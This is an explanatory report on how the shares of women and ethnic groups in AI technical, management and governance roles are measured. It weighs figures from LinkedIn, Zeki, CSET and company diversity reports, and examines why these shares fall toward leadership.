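# Who builds, manages and governs AI: gender and ethnic representation and its effect on AI governance and ethics

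## What do the figures on AI's workforce count?

Representation in artificial intelligence (AI) means the share of women, men and ethnic groups among the people who build AI systems, run AI companies and set the rules for both. It matters outside the industry because employers use AI to sort job applicants, lenders to judge borrowers and police to look for suspects. Carrier Management (2026), reporting on a study by the professional network LinkedIn, describes a growing worry that the industry's lack of diversity will reinforce existing inequalities. One claim behind this worry is that homogeneous leadership, in which most members share a gender, ethnicity or social background, narrows what gets attention in AI governance. Another is that teams with more demographic diversity (in traits such as gender, ethnicity and age) build systems with less algorithmic bias, meaning systematic errors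 about one group or worse treatment of it than of another. Testing either claim requires knowing roughly who holds the jobs now, but published counts of women's share in the United States range from 18% to 34%.

### Three kinds of role

People in technical roles design, train, test or deploy AI systems. They include researchers, engineers and "members of technical staff", a title common in AI labs for people whose work often combines research and engineering. People in management roles direct AI staff, products or budgets, and range from team managers to the C-suite (the chief executive and other top officers). People in governance roles set or check the rules for AI. They include company directors, regulators, advisers on public panels, and staff in ethics, policy and compliance. Some people hold two kinds of role at once, such as a chief executive who also sits on the company's board.

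Most widely quoted figures cover technical roles or a broader group that includes them. CSET, a technology-policy research center at Georgetown University, warns that the usual ways of counting AI workers, by occupation or by skill, combine people who build AI systems, people who use AI tools in other jobs and people whose tasks AI may change. Counting only the builders, CSET found about 519,000 in the United States in March 2026, less than 1% of all employment. These counts miss most governance roles because, for example, a lawyer who drafts AI rules for a ministry usually has no engineering skills to list and no "AI" in their job title.

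### How researchers find out who is who

A company's diversity report draws on personnel records, in which most employees have stated their own gender and, where the law allows the question, their ethnicity. This is good evidence about the people it covers, because nobody has to guess their gender or ethnicity. But it usually leaves out contractors, including many of the people who label data for training AI models, and each company decides for itself what counts as "technical" work. At a conference on inclusion in technology, panelists asked whether Apple should count the staff of the Genius Bar, the help desk in its stores, as engineers, according to IEEE Spectrum's *We Can’t Tell if Tech is Doing Better on Diversity*. In the United States, large employers report staff by sex, ethnicity and job type on a common form, the EEO-1, which the labor law blog OnLabor treated as a starting point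 for proper standards. But its job types are so broad that "professionals" includes both accountants and machine-learning researchers.

Government statisticians also ask people directly, through censuses and labor-force surveys, which reach workers at every employer, including people with no online profile. But the standard US job classification has codes for data scientists and software developers and none for people who train AI models, so statisticians can report the share of women among software developers but not among the developers who work on AI. The group is also small. If AI developers make up less than 1% of workers, a general sample of households will contain few of them.

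Most of the recent figures come from LinkedIn, whose more than 1.3 billion members write their own profiles. According to the appendix to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, LinkedIn's analysts use the gender a member has stated or, failing that, infer it from the pronouns on the profile or the first name. They leave out anyone they cannot classify. In the notes to its 2022 web report *Gender Equity in the Workplace*, LinkedIn recognizes that some members identify as neither man nor woman, but its analysis has only those two categories. The figures therefore omit non-binary people or misclassify them as men or women.

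Figures based on LinkedIn leave out people without a profile. According to its methods page, *LinkedIn data*, the OECD's AI observatory includes a country in its LinkedIn figures only if LinkedIn covers at least 40% of the labor force, so more than half of a country's workers can be missing. It makes an exception for India, which falls below 40%.

The figures also depend on which skills LinkedIn members choose to list. In its 2022 report, LinkedIn found that men in leadership roles list technical skills more often than women in the same industry, and attributed this partly to differences in skills and partly to differences in which skills people choose to show. The figures may therefore miss some women who have AI skills but don't list them, a caution that also appears in the World Economic Forum's *Gender Parity in the Intelligent Age* (2025), written with LinkedIn.

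The remaining method counts people by what they have produced. Zeki, a data company, has identified 658,000 people in 21 countries who have contributed to AI research, data repositories or new models, and the AI Index uses its database for figures on "authors and inventors". This method does not depend on how generously or modestly people describe themselves. But few authors state their gender on a paper, so Zeki estimates it from the probability that a first name belongs to a man or a woman, adjusted for the person's likely country of residence. It treats a name as ambiguous when that probability is between 45% and 55%.

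That band is so narrow that a name belonging to women 60% of the time falls outside it. The method would presumably label everyone with that name a woman and be wrong about 40% of them. Adjusting for where people live helps in most cases, but it can also introduce errors. Andrea is a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in the United States, so an Italian man called Andrea who moves to California may well be counted as a woman. Chinese names written in Latin letters are even harder to classify, because the spelling drops the characters that often signal gender.

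When one gender is much the larger group, random errors of this kind push the measured share of women toward half, so they tend to make AI look more balanced than it is. Suppose a field has 500 women and 1,500 men, making it 25% women, and the method mislabels one person in twenty of each gender. It counts 25 women as men and 75 men as women, which raises the count of women to 550, or 27.5%.

Zeki's data exclude China, and the LinkedIn data supplied to the AI Index cover Hong Kong but not the mainland. This leaves a large gap in any global figure. Stanford HAI counts 30 notable AI models from China in 2025 against 50 from the United States, and reports that China leads the world in AI publications, citations and patent grants. Including China's AI workforce could raise or lower the global share of women, and neither dataset can be used to determine which.

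### Four figures for one country

The United States has the most figures, and they seem to conflict the most. LinkedIn's August 2026 study covered people who started new jobs in 2025. Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026) reports that women were 26% of new hires into AI roles, against half of new hires in other occupations. Women were 18% of people hired as members of technical staff, as CIO Dive also notes. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index has two higher figures, the larger of which is 34.3%, women's share of US "AI talent" on LinkedIn.

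| Women's share | Who is in the count | Stock or flow | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | People hired as member of technical staff in 2025 | Flow | CIO Dive |
| 26% | People hired into any AI role in 2025 | Flow | Axios |
| 27.65% | AI authors and inventors in Zeki's database, 2025 | Stock | Stanford HAI |
| 34.3% | LinkedIn members with two AI engineering skills, or an AI job now or in the past, 2025 | Stock | Stanford HAI |

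A stock is the people who hold a kind of job now, and a flow is the people newly hired into it over some period. A group's share of the stock can differ from its share of the flow for years without either figure being wrong. For example, if 343 of 1,000 AI professionals are women and employers add 200 newcomers, of whom 52 are women, then women make up 26% of the hires. If nobody leaves, their share of the stock falls only from 34.3% to 32.9%.

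LinkedIn records a hire when a member adds a new employer, so an engineer who moves from one AI lab to another counts as a hire but leaves the AI workforce unchanged. A low share of women among hires could therefore partly mean that men in AI change jobs more often than women.

The two hiring figures are consistent because the 26% is an average over many kinds of job. If, for illustration, members of technical staff were a fifth of all AI hires, women would have to be 28% of the rest to produce that average. Axios notes that data annotators, who label the material that models learn from, are split about evenly between men and women. Their median pay is $51,000, compared with $223,000 for members of technical staff. Including annotators in a count of "AI roles" can therefore change the result quite a lot.

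The two commonly cited figures differ because LinkedIn's criteria are much easier to meet. LinkedIn counts people who list two engineering skills on their profile, whether or not they use them at work, while Zeki requires a visible contribution to research, data or models. Both may also count people who have left the field. LinkedIn includes anyone who has ever held an AI job, and Zeki assumes people remain in their last known position when it has no newer information. If women leave AI work more often than men, both figures overstate the share of women in it today.

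Of the four figures, the 18% comes closest to describing who builds the most advanced models, though it covers only one job title and one year of hiring. The 27.65% is a better guide to the wider community of people who create AI methods, but guessing gender from first names is too imprecise to justify the decimals. The 34.3% covers people with AI skills in general. "Between a quarter and a third" is a fair summary of women's share of technical AI work in the United States as a whole, but not of their share at the leading labs.

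These figures are easy to confuse. CIO Dive introduces the LinkedIn numbers as shares of hires but writes in the same sentence that women "held" 20% of head of AI jobs, which would be a share of everyone in those jobs. Comparisons over time can also mislead. WomenTech Network, an organization for women in technology, lists 22% as a global LinkedIn figure for women among AI professionals in 2018 and 30.54% for 2024. A change in the counting rules probably explains most of that rise, because LinkedIn's own series in the AI Index has stayed mostly flat since 2016.

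The figures also depend on which employers count as AI companies. Across the 27 countries in LinkedIn's study, women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% at other companies, according to Carrier Management. The journalist Josie Cox explains that the study defines an AI company as one where at least a tenth of all jobs are explicitly AI-related. A very large technology firm could build leading models and still fall below that threshold because it employs so many sales and support staff.

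### Why ethnicity is harder to count

Most gender statistics use the same two categories, whatever their faults, but ethnic categories differ between countries. "Asian" on an American form covers people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino descent, Brazil's census asks about color or race, and US federal forms have traditionally counted people of Middle Eastern origin as white. France and Germany do not ask about ethnicity in their censuses. Whether someone belongs to a minority also depends on the country. A researcher from Beijing is in the majority at home and in a minority after moving to San Francisco, so a worldwide "minority share" of AI researchers would have no clear meaning.

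Names are a poor guide to ethnicity, though they work tolerably for guessing gender in many countries. An American called Lee may be of Korean, Chinese, English or African descent. The AI Index's talent figures, from both Zeki and LinkedIn, include no breakdown by ethnicity. The remaining sources are national surveys, which cannot isolate AI jobs, and company reports, which mostly cover all staff or "technical" staff.

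### The end of some company reports

Company reports on workforce diversity were never complete. In 2016, 33 technology companies signed a White House pledge to make their workforces look more like the country. *The White House Tech Inclusion Pledge, A Year Later* (Donnelly and Jones, 2017) reports that only seven of them had published any diversity report at the time, and only two had released their full EEO-1 data. The biggest companies disclosed more. Google began publishing its figures in 2014 and later put them in a public database for researchers, arguing that the whole industry needed open, standardized data.

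In November 2025 WIRED reported that some of the largest tech companies had stopped publishing diversity reports. Google and Microsoft skipped their 2025 reports, while Amazon, Apple and Nvidia released theirs, according to HR Brew's *Some tech companies abandon diversity reports as they go mum on DEI* (2025). HR Brew could not learn whether those three would continue. UnHerd (2025) lists Meta, Google and Microsoft among the companies that stopped. The change came during a wider political and legal retreat from diversity programs in the United States.

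Microsoft confirmed to ESG Dive (2025) that it had dropped its 2025 diversity report and would use stories, insights and videos instead, which it called "more dynamic and accessible". Its previous report, from October 2024, had 44 pages, with charts of the workforce over time, pay comparisons between groups and data on departing employees (Turner, 2025, *Microsoft Drops 2025 Diversity Report Amid Wider DEI Retreat*). Readers will find it much harder to track workforce trends from videos than from those charts.

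The loss is worse for ethnicity than for gender. Outsiders can still estimate the share of women at Google or Microsoft from LinkedIn profiles, with the errors described above, but they have no comparable substitute for Black, Hispanic or Asian staff. Both companies' published series end after 2024, just as their spending on AI was rising steeply.

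## How does the share of women change from technical jobs to top management?

Among people who work on AI, women's share barely changes between entry level and director, then falls by about half in the C-suite. Most of the evidence comes from LinkedIn's August 2026 study of about 15,000 companies in 27 countries. At AI companies, women hold 29% of entry-level AI jobs, according to Cox, and 27% of AI jobs across all ranks. LinkedIn found that they hold 13% of "C-suite AI leadership roles". A separate LinkedIn analysis of hiring in the United States gives women's share by job title.

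| Level or title | Women's share | Who is in the count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level AI jobs | 29% | Staff of AI companies, 27 countries | Cox |
| All AI jobs | 27% | Staff of AI companies, 27 countries | Carrier Management |
| Leadership roles involving AI | 31% | Job holders worldwide | Cox |
| Director of AI | 26% | US hires, 2025 | LinkedIn |
| Head of AI | 20% | US hires, 2025 | LinkedIn |
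| Member of technical staff | 18% | US hires, 2025 | LinkedIn |
| C-suite AI leaders | 13% | Executives of AI companies, 27 countries | LinkedIn |

These rows are not steps in a single career path. The 29% for entry-level jobs covers only AI companies, while the 31% for leadership roles appears to cover companies of every kind, so the two figures do not show that women's share rises with seniority. A better comparison for the 31% is 39%, which Cox gives as women's share of all jobs at director level and above. In the United States, women were 26% of the people hired as directors of AI and also 26% of all AI hires, so these figures show no fall in women's share up to that rank.

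Job titles are also a rough guide to seniority. According to Burleigh (2026), in *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*, directors of AI typically earn around $300,000 a year, members of technical staff about $245,000 and heads of AI $236,000. Since heads of AI earn less than directors, many of them probably run small teams at companies where AI is a sideline. Members of technical staff need not manage anyone, yet women got a smaller share of those jobs than of either management title, so women's share depends on the kind of work as well as the rank.

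Reports differ on which jobs the 13% covers. HCAMag's *Women 'remain underrepresented' in AI roles despite jobs boom* applies it to all C-suite positions at AI companies, while Burleigh writes of "tech-related" ones, which is closer to LinkedIn's own wording. If the figure covers only tech-related positions, it probably leaves out many finance and personnel chiefs. Women are relatively common among personnel chiefs, so their share of all executives at AI companies could well be higher than 13%.

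### What the "triple penalty" measures

LinkedIn sums up its findings as a "triple penalty", meaning three gaps in women's share that it estimates separately. LinkedIn defines them as follows:

- The role gap, about 10 percentage points, is the difference between women's share of AI jobs and their share of non-AI jobs.
- The company gap, about 5 points, is the difference between women's share of the workforce at AI-focused companies and at comparable companies that do not focus on AI.
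- The leadership gap, about 15 points, is the difference between C-suite jobs and jobs below executive level.

LinkedIn's statement that "the gender gap" is 15 points wider in the C-suite is ambiguous. Cox takes this to mean that women's share is 15 points lower there, and the unadjusted figures support that reading, since women's share drops from 27% or 29% to 13%, a fall of 14 to 16 points. If "gender gap" instead meant men's share minus women's share, women's share would be only 7.5 points lower.

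Several press accounts changed the comparison. HR Brew describes the 15 points as the difference between C-suites at AI companies and at comparable non-AI firms. That would put women at about 28% of executives at the non-AI firms, whereas Carrier Management gives about 19% for non-AI sectors. Burleigh writes that women's share is "10% lower" in AI roles, when the gap is 10 percentage points. If women hold 40% of non-AI jobs, a share 10% lower is 36%, while a share 10 points lower is 30%.

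Analysts usually calculate gaps like these with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much an outcome differs with one factor when the other factors in the model are the same. LinkedIn refers to "comparable" companies, and Cox reports that its analysts accounted for country and role type, among other factors. Accounting for country matters because AI companies might cluster in places where fewer women do paid work. Their staff would then include fewer women even if they hired the same way as other local companies.

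The gap that remains after such adjustments does not measure discrimination. People in the same country and type of role can still differ in their degrees, their years of experience and the jobs they applied for, and any of these differences could produce a gap without an employer treating women unfairly. The adjustment can also hide discrimination. If managers steer women with engineering degrees into project coordination, an analysis that compares people only within the same type of role will leave out the effect of that steering, although it may be the main thing holding those women back.

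LinkedIn's rule for choosing AI companies could also create part of the 5-point company gap by itself. Among companies with at least 50 members on the site, LinkedIn classifies a company as an AI company if "AI talent" makes up at least 10% of its workforce. That share depends partly on the skills that staff list on their profiles, and men may list skills more readily than equally skilled women. If so, a company with many male engineers would reach 10% more easily than a company with the same expertise and more women.

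Cox's claim that each barrier compounds the others is stronger than the three numbers can support. If the gaps are only added together, they come to 30 points, which implies that women hold about 43% of ordinary jobs outside AI. For the barriers to compound, women's share would have to fall more with rank at AI companies than elsewhere. In the unadjusted figures, it falls 14 points at AI companies, from 27% of AI roles to 13% of top jobs, and 12 points at other companies, from 31% to about 19%, if the 19% counts the same kind of executive. That difference is too small to be strong evidence of compounding.

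Nor is it certain how many countries the study covers. LinkedIn gives 27 in its findings and 24 in its notes on method.

### Is the share rising?

Two well-known series seem to disagree about whether women's share of AI talent is growing. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, using Zeki's database of authors and inventors, finds that the share of women stayed flat from 2010 to 2025 in almost every country. The World Economic Forum (2025), using LinkedIn data, reports that women's share of people listing AI engineering skills rose from 23.5% in 2018 to 29.4% in 2025, and that the gender gap narrowed in 74 of 75 countries.

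Both can be true because many people who list AI skills don't publish research. The group listing these skills on their profiles has grown far beyond the research community and now includes analysts, teachers and software developers in ordinary companies. Suppose women are 20% of researchers and 30% of everyone else with AI skills. If researchers fall from half of the people listing the skills to a tenth, women's share of the total rises from 25% to 29%, even though their share of each group stays the same.

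Some of the rise may also have happened without anyone changing jobs, if women became more willing to list skills they already had, perhaps because employers began asking for them. A shift in the mix of countries is a less likely cause, since the gap narrowed almost everywhere.

LinkedIn's other AI series, which has stayed mostly flat since 2016, also counts people with a present or past AI job, so each year's newcomers have less effect on the total. LinkedIn has also revised its rules, so figures from before and after a revision may not be comparable. *The AI Workforce*, from the OECD's AI observatory, describes the current definition as LinkedIn's "latest methodology". Changes within individual industries were small and went in both directions. Between 2016 and 2023, women's share of AI engineers on LinkedIn rose from 27% to 29% in education and fell from 31% to 28% in financial services.

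The flat share of women among authors and inventors is better evidence about the people who create AI methods. AI research grew enormously between 2010 and 2025, so for the share to stay flat, the people joining the field must, on average, have been about as male as those already there. This counts against the idea that the gap will close by itself as younger people arrive. Out-of-date records in Zeki's database would slow any change in its figures, but a large shift should still have appeared after 15 years of growth.

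Progress is less evident in management. Business Chief's *Women's Leadership Growth Stalls Across Global Markets* reports LinkedIn figures for all industries, in which women's representation in leadership grew by 0.4% a year from 2015 to 2022 but by only 0.3% in total since then. It stalled or fell in 62% of the countries surveyed. AI companies are creating senior posts quickly, with US job advertisements for vice-presidents of AI up about sixfold according to LinkedIn, so the people they hire now will make up much of their top management for some time.

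### Differences between countries

The share of women in AI differs far more between countries than it has changed within most of them in 15 years. According to Stanford HAI, women make up 32.3% of AI authors and inventors in Saudi Arabia and 17.5% in Japan. *The Gender Code* (2025), a paper on how AI governance documents treat gender, cites estimates by Pal and colleagues that women make up 20.3% of people in AI roles in Germany and 22.4% in Sweden, among the lowest shares in the European Union. Because the two sources measure different groups, their figures are not directly comparable.

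The ranking does not match how countries usually rank on women's legal rights or political power, where Sweden is generally near the top and Saudi Arabia well below it. A country's share of women in AI more likely reflects who studies computing and engineering there. Women have long made up a large share of computing students at Saudi universities, while Japan has one of the smallest shares of women among science and engineering graduates of any rich country.

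A country's mix of employers also affects women's share of its AI workforce. On LinkedIn, women's share of AI engineers is below average in manufacturing and technology, which would lower the share in a country whose AI specialists work mainly for carmakers and electronics firms. A country with the same schools and attitudes could have a higher share if universities did most of its AI work.

Some of the 15-point gap between Saudi Arabia and Japan may come from counting errors. Saudi Arabia has a smaller research community, so a few hundred people could noticeably change its percentage. Many of its researchers also come from abroad, and Zeki's method of guessing gender from first names may work differently on their names. The gap is probably too large for such errors to explain fully. It is better evidence that the share of women in AI depends on local conditions than that Saudi companies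 treat women in AI well.

Women's share of the C-suite may vary less between countries. McNamara (2026) reports in *The gendered impact of AI in the C-suite* that it is 15% in Australia and 13% across all the countries in LinkedIn's study. Cox reports that LinkedIn found the same pattern of three gaps in virtually every market.

### Why women's share falls toward the top

Women's share also falls with seniority outside AI. In science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), the World Economic Forum reports that women make up 24.4% of managers and 12.2% of the C-suite, which is close to LinkedIn's C-suite figure of 13% for AI companies. Across all industries, according to Business Chief, women's representation drops by 30% between vice-president and the C-suite. The fall at AI companies therefore probably has causes that also operate in other technical fields, and factors specific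 to AI can explain only part of it.

A shortage of women with relevant degrees is a good explanation for their low share of entry-level jobs. LinkedIn found that 91% of AI workers have at least a bachelor's degree. *Are women missing out on tech jobs?* (Bowman, 2026), an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, argues that education, career preferences and departures from the industry are major factors alongside discrimination. It reports that women earn 21% of US computer science degrees, citing a women-in-technology website that drew on federal statistics. Women's 26% share of AI hires is higher than that, but employers also recruit from mathematics, statistics and other subjects in which women are better represented. The comparison therefore does not show that hiring is fair, but it does suggest that most of the entry-level gap opens before anyone applies for a job.

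Part of the gender gap in technology begins in school. Bowman reports that 27% of young women would consider a career in technology, compared with 62% of young men, and treats this partly as a matter of preference. Many of the young women said that nobody had ever mentioned such a career to them. A preference formed without that information contributes to the gap, but it is weak evidence that women would stay out of AI if they knew more about it.

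Degrees explain the fall in the C-suite much less well. In the mid-1980s women earned about 37% of US bachelor's degrees in computer science, a larger share than at any time since. If top management reflected the classes its members graduated in, the share of women would be higher among executives now around 60 than among new graduates. Many AI executives are younger and studied in the 2000s, when women's share of degrees fell from about 28% to under 20%, so past degrees may explain some of the low figure. But they don't explain why women's share is so much smaller in the C-suite than among directors of AI, many of whom are presumably about the same age.

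Bowman reports that women quit the technology industry more often than men, and the World Economic Forum finds that women are 35.5% of STEM graduates but 29.6% of those in STEM jobs a year later. Small differences in the rate of leaving can build up over a career. For example, if 290 of 1,000 new AI staff were women, and 8% of the remaining women and 5% of the remaining men left each year, the share of women would fall from 29% to about 20% after 15 years. That is still well above 13%, and few people have worked in AI for 15 years.

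It is less clear why women leave. Bowman cites a "bro culture" and reports that 68% of women in technology prefer remote or hybrid work, against 55% of men. HR Brew points to employers cutting back flexible arrangements, which affects women with caring duties most. Recognition may also play a part. CIO Dive quotes Zeki, whose 2024 report found that women in AI receive 30% less "visibility and recognition" than their peers as their careers progress. This could help explain why fewer women reach senior ranks, but visibility is hard to measure. A researcher who publishes less after moving into a company would seem to lose visibility even if colleagues valued their work as highly as before.

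Men and women also tend to do different kinds of AI work. *Mind the gender gap* (Young, Wajcman and Sprejer, 2023), a study of careers in data science and AI, found that women more often held jobs with less status and pay, typically in analytics and data preparation, while men more often held jobs in engineering and machine learning. In LinkedIn's US figures, women are 18% of the people hired as members of technical staff and, according to HCAMag, more than half of those hired as data annotators. LinkedIn notes that annotation requires less specialized education and offers hourly, often remote work, which can fit around caring for a family.

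The sorting of women and men into different jobs is probably the best-supported explanation for why so few women reach top technical posts, because AI companies tend to choose their chief technology officers and chief scientists from among engineers and researchers. Annotators paid by the hour are not on a path to executive jobs. Counting them as AI staff therefore makes the bottom of the industry look more balanced and the drop in women's share toward the top look steeper. These figures can't show how much of the sorting is choice. A woman may take annotation work because she wants the hours, because it was the only job on offer, or because a recruiter never considered her for anything else.

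Many executives at AI companies were never promoted into their jobs. Founders took the top jobs when they started the company, and often filled the others with people they knew from a laboratory or an earlier start-up. Investors then decide which of these companies grow. Carrier Management names two company founders, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Fei-Fei Li of World Labs, among the women who hold top positions in AI. But the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reported in 2023 that companies founded by women accounted for only about 2% of venture capital deals in British AI over a decade.

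Judging investors by that figure requires knowing what share of the companies looking for money were started by women. If that share were 2%, investors would be treating women no worse than men, and the obstacle would lie earlier, in who has the savings, contacts and confidence to start a company. The founder explanation fits the numbers well, since it predicts a sharp drop at the very top and little change below. But LinkedIn's data do not separate founders from executives who were hired or promoted, so they cannot be used to test it.

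Of the explanations, hiring practice has the most vivid but least systematic evidence. *全球AI职位Offer超7成被男性拿下，“阴阳失调”的AI风口？* (2026), which LinkedIn's Chinese account wrote for the technology news site Huxiu, includes an interview with May, a recruiter who worked for several internet companies and, in 2025, for a fast-growing maker of AI agents. May estimated that women were under 10% of the candidates for technical AI jobs. May said that AI start-ups hire quickly, without the standard procedures of large firms, and that there is no agreed definition of AI skill. Some candidates exaggerate their projects, and interviewers who have never done similar work cannot always tell. These conditions favour people who promote themselves and build contacts. May thought men did both more confidently, although the youngest women were catching up.

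Such self-promotion would matter more at higher ranks, where hiring depends less on technical tests and more on reputation, so May's account could explain some of the fall in women's share at the top as well as the low share at the bottom. But it is one recruiter's impression of one part of the Chinese market, and it fits both a shortage of women applying and a tendency to turn them down. If fewer than one candidate in ten is a woman, fairer interviews alone would change the result very little. Outsiders cannot separate the two explanations, because LinkedIn's hiring figures leave out rejected candidates and only employers have records of who applied, reached an interview and got an offer.

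## How does ethnic representation change from technical jobs to top management?

In US technology companies, Asian workers hold a much larger share of technical jobs than of leadership jobs, while the reverse is true for white workers. Black and Hispanic workers hold few jobs of either kind. Most of the evidence covers the technology industry as a whole, because independent AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not regularly publish figures on their staff by ethnicity.

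### Technical jobs in the United States

The broadest source is the American Community Survey, a yearly Census Bureau questionnaire that asks people about their job and ethnicity. CSET used the 2022 survey to study four occupational groups: people who do or could work directly on AI, people who could move into technical AI work with little extra training, product staff, and commercial staff who market or buy AI. Black and Hispanic workers made up a smaller share of each group than of US employment as a whole, and Asian workers made up a larger share. White workers' share was slightly above their share of US employment in three groups and slightly below it in the first, which is the closest to AI development.

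*Tech's diversity crisis is baking bias into AI systems*, a Thomson Reuters Foundation news feature published by Context, reports figures from this analysis. Hispanic workers held about 9% of technical AI jobs but more than 18% of all US jobs, and Black workers held about 8% of technical AI jobs but nearly 12% of all US jobs.

Education probably explains much of why Hispanic and Black workers hold a smaller share of technical jobs than of all jobs. CSET found that nearly three-quarters of people in the technical groups have at least a bachelor's degree. Hispanic people make up very roughly 9% of American adults with a degree and 22% of those without one. For Black people the figures are about 9% and 14%. If employers had filled three-quarters of technical jobs at random from adults with degrees and a quarter from adults without, about 12% of the jobs would have gone to Hispanic workers and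 10% to Black workers. By this estimate, education accounts for about two-thirds of the gap for Hispanic workers and half of it for Black workers. What people studied, where they live, which jobs they applied for and how employers treated them could all contribute to the rest.

CSET also found that the number of Hispanic workers in the technical groups grew by about 50% between 2018 and 2022, compared with 10% in the workforce as a whole. Some of this growth may come from people answering differently after the Census Bureau changed its ethnicity questions in 2020. But everyone got the new questions, so they are unlikely to explain why the increase was five times as large in the technical groups.

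A bigger problem is that CSET's four groups include many people who don't build AI. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimates that CSET's older definition now covers nearly 28 million Americans, of whom fewer than 2% build AI. The census shares therefore describe American computing and engineering in general. If one in 20 technical workers built AI and none of those builders were Black, the Black share of all technical workers could still be 8%, as long as it was 8.4% among the rest.

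Their newer count has no breakdown by ethnicity, and its method makes one hard to add. They estimate the share of job advertisements in each occupation that involve building AI (52% for data scientists) and multiply it by the number of people employed in that occupation. This produces a headcount without identifying the people in it. Applying the census's ethnicity figures for data scientists would mean assuming that those who build AI have the same ethnic mix as those who don't.

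Company reports are narrower but closer to AI development. Google (2023) reports that its US technical staff were 50.9% Asian, 42.4% white, 6.2% Hispanic and 4.1% Black. The shares add up to more than 100% because Google counts people of mixed background in every group they name.

White men's share of Google's US technical staff fell from 53.4% in 2014 to 33.4% in 2023, which is close to their share of all US workers and slightly below the 34.7% of technical staff who were Asian men. Context calls AI "a field dominated by white men", which would have been a fair description of Google's technical staff in 2014. Men still hold almost three-quarters of these jobs, but it is wrong to call Google's technical staff "overwhelmingly white".

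Many Asian staff are immigrants, but employers rarely publish where their staff were born. Studies of researchers usually use the country of their first degree instead. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, did this for researchers who published at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the top-tier researchers working in the United States, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. These figures cover only people who publish, and they can't be used to measure ethnicity because a Chinese American who studied in Boston counts as American. Indian immigrants are more prominent in engineering, and people born in India receive roughly seven in ten H-1B visas, the main US work permit for skilled staff.

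### From technical staff to leadership

A 2016 report by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) compared professional and executive jobs across the high-tech sector, using 2014 data. Asian Americans held 19.5% of professional jobs but 10.6% of executive jobs. Black workers held 5.3% and 2%, and Hispanic workers 5.3% and 3.1%, while white workers held 68% and 83.3%. A 2024 EEOC report, with data up to 2022, again found Black and Hispanic workers under-represented in high-tech jobs.

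Google's 2023 report allows a finer comparison because it divides each ethnic group by gender and separates technical from non-technical staff. It has no category for middle managers, the level between engineers and senior leaders.

| Group | Technical staff | Non-technical staff | Leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 33.4% | 26.2% | 41.5% |
| White women | 9.0% | 32.0% | 18.9% |
| Asian men | 34.7% | 10.3% | 21.6% |
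| Asian women | 16.3% | 15.5% | 10.6% |
| Black men | 2.9% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Hispanic men | 4.9% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Hispanic women | 1.3% | 6.1% | 1.6% |

For men and women combined, the Asian share falls from 50.9% of technical staff to 32.3% of leaders, while the white share rises from 42.4% to 60.3%. The Hispanic share also falls, from 6.2% to 4.3%. The Black share is slightly higher among leaders (5.2%) than among technical staff (4.1%), so the pattern in the EEOC's figures does not hold for every group at every company.

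In Microsoft's last report, from 2024, Black and Hispanic people make up a smaller share of executives than of US staff. HR Brew's *At Microsoft, DE&I is a feature, not a fad* (2024) reports that US staff were 35.9% Asian, 8% Hispanic and 6.6% Black, and that Black and Hispanic people held "less than 5%" of executive roles. That must mean less than 5% each, since BW People's *Microsoft’s 2024 Diversity Report Highlights Key Workforce Gains & Pay Equity Initiatives* gives 4.3% for Black staff at partner and executive level and 4.6% for Hispanic executives. HR Brew also reports that 54.6% of Microsoft's workforce "globally" belongs to a racial or ethnic minority, but this is probably a US figure too, because the three US shares already add up to 50.5% without Indigenous and multiracial staff.

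Newer figures are getting scarcer. Governance Intelligence reports that Nvidia removed diversity disclosures from its 2026 annual filing.

### Why the Asian share falls

One possible reason is that executives come from non-technical jobs, such as law, sales and finance, as well as technical ones. Only about a quarter of Google's non-technical staff in the United States are Asian, so a leadership group drawn from both kinds of job would have a smaller share of Asian people than the engineering staff does.

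If the mix of departments were the whole explanation, each group's share of leadership would fall between its shares of technical and non-technical staff in the table. Asian men's share does, so the mix could in principle explain their entire decline, but only if slightly more than half of all leaders came from the non-technical side, where about a quarter of staff work. The mix can't fully explain the decline for Asian women, who are about 16% of both kinds of staff but 10.6% of leaders. White men's share of leadership is also above both of their staff shares, and Hispanic men's is below both of theirs. Departments may therefore explain some of the decline, but something else also contributes.

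Another possible reason is that people take years to reach the top. The Asian share of Google's US staff rose from 31.5% in 2014 to 44.8% in 2023, but the company's leaders in 2023 resembled its staff in 2014. Asian men were 21.6% of leaders in 2023 and 21.4% of all US staff in 2014, and Asian women were 10.6% and 10.0%.

There are two reasons to be cautious about attributing the Asian gap to the time staff take to rise into leadership. First, Asian people already made up only 24.2% of Google's leaders in 2014, compared with 31.5% of its staff. Delay can explain that gap only if Google's workforce was much less Asian in the early 2000s, before it published any figures. Second, companies can also hire leaders from outside. HR Grapevine (2025) reports that in 2020 Google set a target of increasing by 30% the share of leaders from under-represented groups, which covered Black, Hispanic and Native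 American staff. The Black share of its US leaders doubled from 2.6% to 5.2% in three years, partly through outside hiring. If delay is the main cause of the Asian gap, Asian people should make up about 45% of Google's leaders by the early 2030s, but Google's published figures end too early for outsiders to check this.

Departures do not explain why Asian employees hold a smaller share of senior posts than of technical jobs at Google. In the 2023 report, they made up about half of the company's US technical workforce but 46.5% of those who left it, so they left somewhat less often than others. If everyone with the same years of service were equally likely to be promoted, staying longer should have raised their share of senior posts.

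Some Asian engineers may stay with their employer because moving is difficult. An engineer on an H-1B visa can only move to an employer that will sponsor them, and people born in India can wait more than a decade for permanent residence. Meanwhile, a promotion into a very different job can force the company to repeat part of the residence application. These rules make it harder for an engineer to bargain for a senior job and give them some reason to avoid one. But companies do not publish promotion rates by visa status, and "Asian" covers both recent arrivals and people whose grandparents were born in California.

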